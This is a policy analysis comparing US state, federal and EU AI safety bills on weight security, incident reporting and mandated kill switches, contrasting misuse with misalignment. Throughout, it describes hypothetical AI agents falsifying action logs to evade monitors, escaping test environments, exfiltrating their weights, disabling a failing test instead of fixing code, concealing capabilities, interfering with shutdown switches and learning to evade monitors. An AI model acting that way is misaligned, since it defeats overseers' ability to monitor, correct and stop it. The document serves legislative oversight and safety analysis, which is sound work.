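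The FRONTIER Act's list of framework contents has no matching item but has related ones. Under the Act, a developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, while SB 53 requires such a review only before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Both also require summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act also requires a developer to explain how it identifies critical safety incidents, which include loss of control. A developer could hardly identify loss of control without monitoring its agents, but the bill doesn't specify the type of monitoring.

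### Protecting the weights

Securing model weights matters for both misuse and misalignment, because the developer loses control of a copy whether a thief steals it or a misaligned model sends it to an outside server.

Stopping a human thief from taking a model's weights requires somewhat different defenses from stopping an AI agent. A company needs strong passwords, locked server rooms and staff checks to stop a thief. But an agent that does research inside the company may already have legitimate access to the weights, so those measures won't stop it. The company also has to limit where the agent can send data. A cap on outgoing traffic would slow down both, because weights are very large files.

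SB 53 requires a framework to cover security against unauthorized modification or transfer of unreleased weights "by internal or external parties." A dishonest employee is clearly an internal party, but a model may not count as a party. The FRONTIER Act omits those words, so it covers an unauthorized transfer regardless of who or what makes it. This wording is better for misalignment and covers misuse just as well.

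The word "modification" is also useful in both texts, because a saboteur might alter a model so that it helps him later, and an agent with access to training systems might alter itself or another model. Neither provision applies once a developer has published the weights.

### What the frameworks leave to developers

The California legislature's findings in SB 53 refer to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions," and list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. But apart from the item on internal use, the duties that follow are general. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how it "approaches" thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security and governance. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and how to respond when a model crosses a threshold.

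The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill was stricter. It would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail." At one stage the bill also included annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

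There are good reasons for general wording. Detailed rules about testing chatbots would have fit agents poorly a year later, and a developer may understand its own model's dangers better than a legislator does. But a developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so promising to test every agent for a tendency to evade monitoring makes it liable if it skips a test. It risks much less by promising to "consider relevant behavioral evidence." Publication may embarrass a company whose framework is vague, but only if someone outside the company reads it carefully.

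This freedom probably leaves a larger gap for misalignment than for misuse. A developer testing for misuse can ask virologists or security experts what an attacker would need, but no similar group of experts can tell it how a misaligned model would behave. A developer could also decide in good faith to do little testing of a model's tendencies because it considers the methods immature.

The FRONTIER Act starts with almost the same list but leaves less to the developer's discretion. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements could include separate tests of capabilities and tendencies. Large developers would also need a yearly audit by a third party with no financial ties to them.

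The FRONTIER Act's auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework and assess its internal controls, but they wouldn't have to judge whether the framework was adequate. A developer that promised no tests of its models' tendencies, and ran none, could pass. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies this weakness in a similar proposal from OpenAI, under which auditors would check only whether a company had followed its framework.

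The FRONTIER Act also omits SB 53's separate item on applying mitigations after an assessment finds a risk. The bill's list refers to reviewing "such mitigation" but has no item on carrying it out. This may be a drafting slip, since the bill's definition of a framework mentions mitigating risk, but the sponsors could fix it in the revised text.

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on stopping systems and suspending accounts. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

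### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a test of whether their precautions are adequate. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk," considering the probability and size of each. Outside bodies licensed by the Under Secretary would apply this standard at least every six months, to internal use as well as public release. Developers in the middle tier would be subject to the framework and the audit but not this test.

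Here is how it might work for misuse, using invented figures except for the biology trial's estimate. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year. Without the model, the chance that a novice releases a pathogen that kills 100,000 people is 1 in 10,000 each year, or 10 expected deaths a year. If the model makes such a release 1.4 times as likely, it adds 4 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the added harm comes to $40 million a year, far less than the benefits, so the model passes easily.

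Read literally, the standard allows a model with no safeguards if its benefits already outweigh its added risk. It wouldn't require a filter that removed nine-tenths of that risk, even if the filter cost very little. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

Now suppose the pathogen could kill 100 million people. The added risk becomes 4,000 expected deaths, or $40 billion, and the model fails. With the filter, the figure falls to $4 billion and the model passes, so the standard now requires the safeguard. The result depends heavily on a guess about the worst possible outbreak, which the trial didn't measure. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is also for single laboratory tasks, and the effect on a whole attack could be quite different.

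For misalignment, suppose testers give the same model 1,000 jobs as an agent and it never evades control. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of evasion is below about 3 in 1,000 jobs. If customers give it a million jobs a year, it could still evade control up to about 3,000 times a year at rates within that limit.

Most escapes would presumably do little harm. If one in a million caused $10 billion in damage, the expected loss from 3,000 escapes would be $30 million, and the model would pass. If one in a thousand did, the expected loss would be $30 billion, and the model would fail. The tests give no basis for choosing between these rates. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even the limit of 3 in 1,000 is unreliable.

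Misuse is easier to assess than misalignment, because researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't. Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measurement. She finds that tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities also lack agreed methods. But with misalignment, an assessor could reach almost any conclusion without making an obvious mistake.

The bill gives assessors a reason to be careful, because an assessor could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An assessor could also subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so that biologists could examine uplift while another group tested agents.

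The bill is less clear about what happens to a developer that fails. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it was responding to the recommended corrections, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to respond, but apparently not for falling below the standard. However, the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the assessor decided that the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

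## What must be reported, and when

An outside assessor under the FRONTIER Act may report on a developer only twice a year. If something goes wrong in between, the government will usually learn of it from the developer's own incident report.

A reporting duty has five parts: the event, what the developer must know before the duty applies, the deadline, the recipient, and what the recipient may do with the report. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Under Secretary must review the report and give Congress anonymized totals every year. After an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary can order an extra outside assessment.

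The reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never reads its AI agents' logs may never have to report what they did. Evidence of misuse is often outside the company. Police may investigate a poisoning for months before the developer learns that its chatbot helped.

### Loss of control needs no harm, but misuse does

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

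- Someone or something gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to elicit the deception.

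Loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt. If an agent escapes its developer's test environment and does nothing else, the developer would probably have to report it within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so the developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the agent off at any time. It might also argue that a harmless escape isn't serious, citing the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, whom Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted on "timely reporting of serious safety incidents." This second argument is weak because the drafters required harm for another item on the list of reportable incidents but not for loss of control.

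Misuse is reportable mainly under the harm item, which applies only after a catastrophe has happened. If a man makes a toxin with a chatbot's help and kills 12 people, the toll is well below the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The natural reading is that no catastrophic risk has materialized, though a prosecutor could argue that one has in part. The sponsors presumably don't want the duty to report to depend on that argument.

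The bill also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for telling law enforcement about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a user has obtained instructions for a toxin and writes that he will release it tomorrow, the bill doesn't require the developer to call the police, because no one has been harmed. Most companies would call anyway, but it is strange that a law about catastrophes doesn't require them to.

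A separate duty to report catastrophic risk closes little of the gap. The bill creates a confidential channel through which large developers can report on catastrophic risk from any of their frontier models, but it requires them to send only a regular summary of risks from *internal* use. That summary would cover misuse only by insiders, such as an employee who uses the model to plan a theft. A developer could also report that customers keep bypassing its safeguards to get weapons advice, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

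For very large developers, the outside assessor must also file a supplemental report within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favorable assessment no longer holds. A jailbreak that reliably gets a model to give weapons advice could well trigger this requirement. However, the assessor would be reporting that the safeguards are inadequate, not that somebody is trying to build a weapon.

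The bill treats misuse and misalignment differently, except in the case of weight theft. The developer must report a theft even if it has not yet caused harm, whether a criminal took the weights to run the model without safeguards or the model copied itself to an outside server. This makes sense, because in the first hours the developer may not know who or what moved the files.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

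The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, has a much longer list. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, sponsored the bill. Its text is dated June 23, 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have seven days to report "reportable activity" after they know or reasonably believe it has occurred, and less time if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They would report to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also decide which models and developers the bill covers.

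A developer must report behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. The bill covers failed attempts and sets no minimum level of danger, so a developer would have to report a coding agent that gave itself access to a single folder without authorization.

Moran's bill exempts test behavior from reporting only if the behavior came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production deployment, and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. The FRONTIER Act exempts all deception in such evaluations. Moran's narrower exemption is better for early warning, since deception in a test may be the first sign that customers' copies of the model will deceive their operators.

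**Weight theft.** This item covers completed thefts, attempts with a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to send out weights on its own. The passage about models ends with "outside of a testing environment," which could mean either that the attempt must happen outside a test or that the weights must be going outside one. A model's attempt to send its weights out of a test is covered only under the second reading.

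**Cyber capability.** The developer reports a model's ability to materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software, industrial systems or infrastructure when that ability reaches a level that could pose serious risks, even if nobody has launched an attack.

**Automated AI research.** A developer must report evidence that a model, "when unprompted," has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to expect serious implications for security or public safety. Such a capability is neither misuse nor misalignment, though it could bring more dangerous models sooner. The "unprompted" condition is puzzling. The Associated Press reported in December that frontier models were writing their own internal code, but if engineers assign that work, a developer could say the model was prompted.

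**Weapons uplift.** This item covers capabilities that could give people the means they would otherwise lack to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. As with cyber capability, these are reportable even if no one has tried to use them for this purpose.

The bill therefore treats misuse mostly as a capability and misalignment as a behavior. A developer reports that its model could help a terrorist even if no terrorist has asked, but it reports misalignment when the model acts in a misaligned way. This fits what developers can find out, since they can test for uplift before release, while a tendency to evade oversight may appear only after months of ordinary work.

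The drawback of a capability report is that it contains no information about who is using the capability. It may also contain nothing new, because the Secretary must give particular weight to these same capabilities when choosing which models to cover. Many covered models would therefore require a report as soon as the bill applied to them.

The last named item, near misses, partly corrects this. A developer must report when one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was avoided only because of something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. The bill's examples of such factors include "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user."

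If a chatbot gives a man full instructions for making a nerve agent and he lacks the skill to follow them, the developer must report a near miss. A chemistry student who gets the same instructions out of curiosity is a harder case. Her lack of intent is one of the bill's examples, but a developer could argue that harm was never reasonably likely. The better view is that the safeguard failed and the outcome depended on who asked.

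The drafting could also be more precise. The item refers to "an incident or harm of a type described" in the earlier items, but the weapons item describes a capability rather than an incident or harm. The drafters surely meant the attack that the capability makes possible, and they should say so. The Secretary could fix some of these problems by rule, since the bill lets the Secretary add capabilities and incidents to the list.

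### Harm and deadlines in state and European law

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists nearly the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the FRONTIER Act, but it counts weight theft and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended 2026 form, has the same limit. If an escaped agent emptied a company's servers and hurt no one, neither law would require a report under the loss-of-control item, although the deception item might apply.

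The states set a lower reporting threshold for misalignment than for misuse. A developer that loses control of its model must report the incident if it injures even one person. If a user harms someone with a chatbot's help, the developer must report it only when a catastrophic risk has materialized.

Before it was amended, New York's law would have required developers to report incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. That wording was broader than the amended version and could have covered a harmless escape by a model, and perhaps a harmless misuse attempt.

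The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences. Its Code of Practice sets deadlines by the type of incident, regardless of whether a person intended the harm. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. The five-day category includes cases where a model exfiltrates its own weights, so the rules also give some early warning of misalignment.

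| Text | When loss of control counts | When misuse counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Without harm | After a catastrophic risk has materialized | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | When a model attempts to evade control | When a model has a listed capability, or luck alone prevented serious harm | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief |
| California SB 53 | After death or bodily injury | After a catastrophic risk has materialized | 15 days from discovery |
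| New York RAISE Act | After death or bodily injury | After a catastrophic risk has materialized | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | After serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | After serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident |

California's 15-day reporting deadline, which the AI Kill Switch Act would also set, is long for either misuse or misalignment. If infections from an engineered pathogen double every three days, they will increase 32-fold in 15 days but only double in 72 hours. A deadline that starts at "discovery" may also start later than one that starts at "reasonable belief," because a developer can say that it is still investigating. California and New York both require reports of imminent danger within 24 hours, but their rules have the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's.

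New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the federal FRONTIER Act passed, developers might not have to satisfy three separate reporting systems, because both state laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. New York would still require a copy of each report. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal bill, as introduced, would also bar new state duties on incident reporting, but under Trahan's planned revision a state could still require reports of attempted misuse.

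### Two foiled attempts

Suppose a developer stops two incidents in the same week, before either has hurt anyone. In the first, a man asks its commercial chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A filter blocks every useful answer, and the developer closes his account. In the second, an AI agent doing routine work inside the company tries to falsify its action log so that its monitor won't see a forbidden step. A permission setting blocks the change, and an engineer stops the agent.

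Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has nothing to report about the man. It is less clear whether the developer must report what the agent did. The engineer stopped the agent, so the developer probably never lost control of it. Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique, but the developer must report it only if the attempt demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company could decide that a doctored log in a routine job falls well short of that. The bill so provides less warning of failed evasion than its treatment of loss of control suggests.

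SB 53 and the RAISE Act lead to the same results because their deception items are almost identical to the FRONTIER Act's. The EU rules probably don't require a report of either attempt, since neither caused serious harm or a serious breach.

The AI Incident Reporting Act clearly covers the agent's case, which the developer would have seven days to report. The man's request does not count as a near miss, because the developer's filter stopped him. If tests with the filter off show that the model would have given him real uplift, the developer must report that capability. It need not mention that anyone tried to use it, so the man could move to another company's chatbot the next day without the government hearing of him.

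If the filter had failed and the man had been unable to follow the instructions, the near-miss item would probably apply. The other texts still wouldn't require a report.

### Early warning and its costs

The main reason to require reports of harmless misalignment is that many harmless failures may come before a harmful one. Suppose one in every 1,000 attempts by an agent to evade monitoring causes serious harm. A law that requires reports only after serious harm would leave nearly all of these attempts unreported, even though each may reveal a fault that every copy of the model shares.

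Outsiders also have little chance of finding these events. An agent's failed attempt to alter a log may leave a trace only on the developer's servers, whereas a poisoner leaves chemicals, purchases and sometimes victims that police can find. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them."

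This argument is weaker for a blocked weapons request, which mostly shows that the filter worked, but it is nearly as strong for a safeguard that failed, because a jailbreak that works for one user may work for thousands. One of them may know enough chemistry to do harm. The near-miss item in Moran's bill accounts for this, while the FRONTIER Act does so only indirectly, through its outside assessors.

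Moran's bill might generate so many reports that Commerce misses a serious one. At the invented rate above, a company whose agents did a million jobs a day would have to report 100 attempts daily, most of them trivial. A drafter could require prompt reports of serious attempts and quarterly counts of the rest. The FRONTIER Act's deception item already has a severity test, but its catastrophic-risk standard is probably too high for an early warning.

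A duty to report every attempt at misuse would produce a large number of reports. Many people test a chatbot's limits as a joke, and reporting them would send private conversations to the government. A duty to report only credible plans and serious safeguard failures would avoid most of these reports.

Another objection is that reporting duties reward ignorance, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that barely looks. Moran's answer is to protect developers that report. Under the U.S. House text, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or punish that developer. There are exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A developer that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and the Secretary could subpoena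 records to check compliance, a power that the FRONTIER Act's reporting section lacks.

These protections may go too far. If reports showed that one company's agents regularly evaded their monitors, then to restrict that company, an agency would have to either show that the restriction would prevent a risk to public safety or find the evidence elsewhere.

Developers may also make their models better at hiding misbehavior, which is a more difficult problem. If a company retrains a model each time a monitor catches it, the number of reports will fall whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only learned to evade the monitor. Companies already have a reason to retrain this way, since customers don't want evasive agents, but a reporting duty could strengthen it. To interpret the number of reports, regulators would need to know how many jobs the developer monitored and whether it had trained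 the model against the same monitor. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary issue regulations requiring incident reports to include both facts.

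## Shutdown duties written for a model out of control

A prompt report about an escaped AI agent does little good if the company running the agent can't stop it. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, as well as the finished model and any modified versions that the developer controlled.

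The shutdown duty covered training, which mattered mostly for misalignment, since customers can't misuse a model before its release. Otherwise the duty could have worked against either risk. A developer had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and it could have included widespread misuse among them.

If the duty had extended to copies outside the developer's control, no developer could have complied after publishing a model's weights, so the bill would in effect have banned open-weight models above its threshold. Open-source developers raised this objection to an early draft, and Wiener amended the bill to state explicitly that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The duty therefore didn't cover open-weight copies, which are the easiest to misuse.

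SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, though a large developer could still promise in its published framework to shut a model down after a critical safety incident.

In Congress, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has tried to bring the duty back. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act goes further than SB 1047 and Kennedy's bill because it would let a federal official order a company to use the switch.

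### Who would have to keep a switch

The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds are $100 million worth of computing and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system, including affiliates' revenue from it. The Act applies whether the company operates the system itself or another one that incorporates it, but only if the company offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.

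In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, reads the bill as broader than the state laws because it covers companies that build systems on top of frontier models as well as the models' developers. But she doesn't think it would cover an ordinary business that uses a product with ChatGPT inside, partly because very few companies would reach the revenue threshold.

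The revenue condition creates a gap for new companies. If a company releases its first frontier model in March, it has no revenue from the previous year and so no duty to keep a switch, even though a model's faults may be least known in its first months. A company that only publishes its weights probably isn't covered either, because a downloadable file is not a hosted service.

The computing threshold has a different problem, since the bill uses the "prevailing market price" of cloud computing without fixing a date. If prices halved, a system that took $150 million worth of computing to develop would cost $75 million at the new prices. A company could argue that the system now fell below the threshold, though it would be just as capable as before.

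The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could correct these problems. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives it no express power to update the definition of covered incidents, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would determine which incidents the bill covers. Congress or the courts would therefore have to deal with any faults in that definition.

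### What the switch must be able to do

CISA would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a model to produce outputs
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't explain how these differ. If a company ends its customers' access, nobody outside the company can misuse the system, but an agent working on the company's own servers keeps running. Stopping inference would halt the agent too. "Shut down" presumably means something more than stopping inference, perhaps including stopping any further training, but the bill, unlike SB 1047, doesn't mention training.

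The bill also lacks SB 1047's explicit limit to copies the developer controls. It refers to the technology "of such covered entity," which could mean only the copies the company runs or also those that customers run on their own machines. CISA would probably choose the narrower meaning, because companies could actually comply with it.

Suspending an account is the bill's main tool against misuse. The company must be able to do this when it or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies the account as posing a risk of a covered incident or "a violation of law or the terms of service." This covers a user who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, even if nobody has died and the model has done nothing the user didn't want.

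It also covers much smaller cases, such as a customer sharing a password against the terms of service. The bill sets no standard of evidence the Secretary must meet to identify an account, and it allows appeals only by companies that receive emergency orders, not by users who lose access.

Even so, companies need to build tools like this before an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, Roll Call reported, so it suspended access for everyone. The account-level capability in the bill might not have solved that problem, because a company has to know which accounts to suspend before it can use it.

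CISA would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the whole system. It might also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

Some of these measures would help more with one risk than the other. Returning to an earlier version could fix misalignment caused by a recent round of training, but not a fault the earlier version already had. Disabling an agent's ability to run commands would stop it from breaking into networks, whether or not a user had told it to, but would do nothing about a chatbot that gives advice on poisons. Slowing a system down might give engineers time to understand what a misbehaving agent is doing. It would barely affect a poisoner, who needs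 only a few good answers.

The rules requiring these capabilities are due after 90 days, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies would therefore have to build their switches before seeing the government's advice, unless the rules gave them more time to comply.

### What counts as a covered incident

An emergency order requires a covered incident, which must happen outside red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

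- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's conduct is "unintended by a developer or operator" and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

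The drafters clearly had misalignment in mind. The bill's four examples of loss of control include a system that subverts its monitoring, changes its safety restrictions without authorization, or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. None of the examples mentions a weapon, a criminal, a hostile government, or a user who gets dangerous help from a model that is working normally.

Only the item on unintended conduct requires harm. The Secretary could therefore issue an order after an agent had hidden its activity but before it had hurt anyone. But some covered incidents would be trivial. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a program, and the agent instead switches off the test that the program keeps failing. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal and changed an operational rule without authorization. The company would have to report this as a covered incident, and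 the Secretary could issue an order about it.

People can also cause some covered incidents deliberately. The sabotage item doesn't specify who interferes with the shutdown, so it would apply to an employee paid by a competitor to block it. The concealment item requires the system to do the hiding, but a person committing fraud could have told it to. Covering these cases is reasonable, because a company that can't monitor or stop its own system has a serious problem even if a person caused it.

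Dangerous capabilities are a clearer omission. At a conference in October, Lieu said that people must be able to turn a system off if it goes rogue or has "capabilities you did not expect," according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His bill would require the company to be able to do so, but the Secretary could not order a shutdown solely because a released model turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens. Having a capability is not a covered incident unless the model conceals it.

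### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but doesn't need their agreement. The order can require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, including any of the four capabilities. This limit is the main protection for the company with the coding agent, since shutting down a whole system over one disabled test would be hard to justify.

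The incident must also have already occurred. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* correctly describes the emergency order as following a serious incident. But in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the bill for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm." Under the bill, a credible risk is a reason for the graduated measures that CISA might require companies to be able to take, but it is not enough for an emergency order.

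After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (recorded data on how the system has been running). It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The preserved records are useful for either risk, because investigators could study the weights to find the source of a fault or use the telemetry to trace a criminal.

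The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must comply in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is denied if there is no response by then. A company could therefore have its system offline for a week before it got an answer. It can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the Secretary must lift it, which is a serious omission because an order could shut down a company's main product.

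The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules, such as the duty to maintain the four capabilities, and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A $20 million daily fine could ruin a company just above the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from its system, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine and keep the system running. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

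A provision on minor violations may weaken these shutdown duties. Under the bill, a failure caused by a "technical defect" isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty reporting form. But a software bug that disables a kill switch is also a technical defect, and the company could fix it three weeks after the emergency and argue that it never broke the law. The sponsors should exclude failures during an emergency order from this provision.

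### A user who deliberately kills 20 people

Suppose a man pays for a commercial AI agent and tells it to break into a water plant's control system and raise the dose of a treatment chemical. The agent does so, and 20 people die, as he intended. This is plainly misuse, but whether it is also a covered incident depends on the phrase "unintended by a developer or operator."

The word "or" is ambiguous here. The conduct could count if either the developer or the operator did not intend it, or only if neither of them did. Ordinary English favors the second meaning. For example, a sign that bars children "unaccompanied by a parent or guardian" keeps out only children who have neither with them.

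The first meaning still has some merit. If a developer secretly built a harmful behavior into its model, the developer would have intended the resulting deaths, but the hospital operating the model would not. Under the "neither" reading, those deaths would not count as resulting from unintended conduct, and it would be strange for a law about dangerous AI systems to leave them out.

It also matters whether the man is an operator, a term the bill doesn't define. Normally he would be only a user, because the company runs the agent on its own servers and he gives it a task. The bill's notice provision refers to "each operator or user," which suggests these are different people. But if he connected the company's model to hacking software on his own server and ran the whole system himself, he would be operating it in the plain sense of the word. The bill elsewhere describes companies that build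 on a model as operating a system that incorporates it.

| The man's role | If it is enough that either did not intend the conduct | If neither may have intended the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| User only | Covered | Covered |
| User and operator | Covered | Not covered |

The wording therefore excludes his attack only if he counts as an operator and "or" means "neither". If he is an ordinary customer, which is more common, the attack seems to be covered under both readings. The drafters wrote about misalignment, but almost all misuse is also unintended by the developer and the company that runs the service.

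Read literally, the loss-of-control item could cover even more, because the agent was pursuing the man's goal, which neither its developer nor its operator intended. The attack would then count as a loss-of-control scenario before anyone had died. Any crime that a customer persuades an agent to commit would also count, even though the agent does exactly what the customer asks.

A court might resist this result because the rest of the definition is about systems that evade control. The provision on suspending accounts also lists "a covered incident" separately from "a violation of law or the terms of service," which suggests that the drafters saw ordinary misuse as something different. However, Lieu's office said the bill would also address models with "insufficient guardrails," which sounds like misuse. Both arguments are reasonable, but the plain words of the item on unintended conduct probably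 favor covering the water plant attack.

The answer changes if the man only asked a chatbot for advice and then poisoned the water himself. The item requires the *system's* conduct to cause the deaths. Giving advice may be conduct, but the company would argue that the man caused the deaths by acting on it. The bill therefore covers misuse more easily when an agent carries out the attack than when a chatbot explains how to do it, even though the same number of people die.

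If the attack is a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to suspend the man's account and any others with the same pattern of use. The Secretary might also order the company to block the agent from industrial control systems until the company had fixed its safeguards. A full shutdown would rarely be proportionate unless the safeguards had failed for many users at once. If the police had already arrested the man and nobody else knew his method, even a short shutdown would be hard to justify.

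If the attack isn't a covered incident, the Secretary can't issue an emergency order. The Secretary could still identify the man's account as posing a risk of a violation of law, and the company would need to be able to suspend it. But the bill doesn't require the company to use that ability. In practice, any sensible company would close the account of a man who had just killed 20 people. The lack of a requirement matters more when the company and the government disagree about whether a user is dangerous.

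The sponsors could exclude misuse by requiring that the conduct be unintended by the developer, the operator and the user. Or they could cover it by adding a separate item for deaths that a user causes with substantial help from the system, and limiting the order to account-level measures unless those would fail. If they leave the wording alone, a company and the Secretary might argue about the meaning of "or" during an emergency.

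### Would a mandated switch help?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that it was "very unlikely" the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had done it, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). During those five days, the Secretary might not have known which company to send an order to.

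This is a good argument against relying on government orders, but a weaker one against requiring companies to have a shutdown switch. A company can stop its agent without knowing who the victim is. It only needs to notice that the agent is doing something wrong and be able to act within minutes. Even after one break-in, stopping the agent can prevent a second.

The bill does little to make sure that a company notices when a system should be stopped, and it doesn't require monitoring of agents. It also sets no limit on how long a company can take to stop a system after deciding to. CISA could perhaps add a limit when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. Without one, a company could comply with a procedure that requires a meeting and takes two days.

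A capable model might also interfere with the switch, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out. A company can guard against this by putting the switch where the model can't reach it, for example in a separate system that cuts the power or network connection to its servers. This works only while the model is still on those servers. The switch also has to work under realistic conditions, but the bill requires no drills and mandates verification only after an emergency order, so the switch could go untested until an emergency.

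Thierer also objects that companies would meet the legal requirement and stop there, which would create "a false baseline of safety" instead of competition to be safer. This sometimes happens with safety rules, and an untested shutdown switch could make a company look safer than it is.

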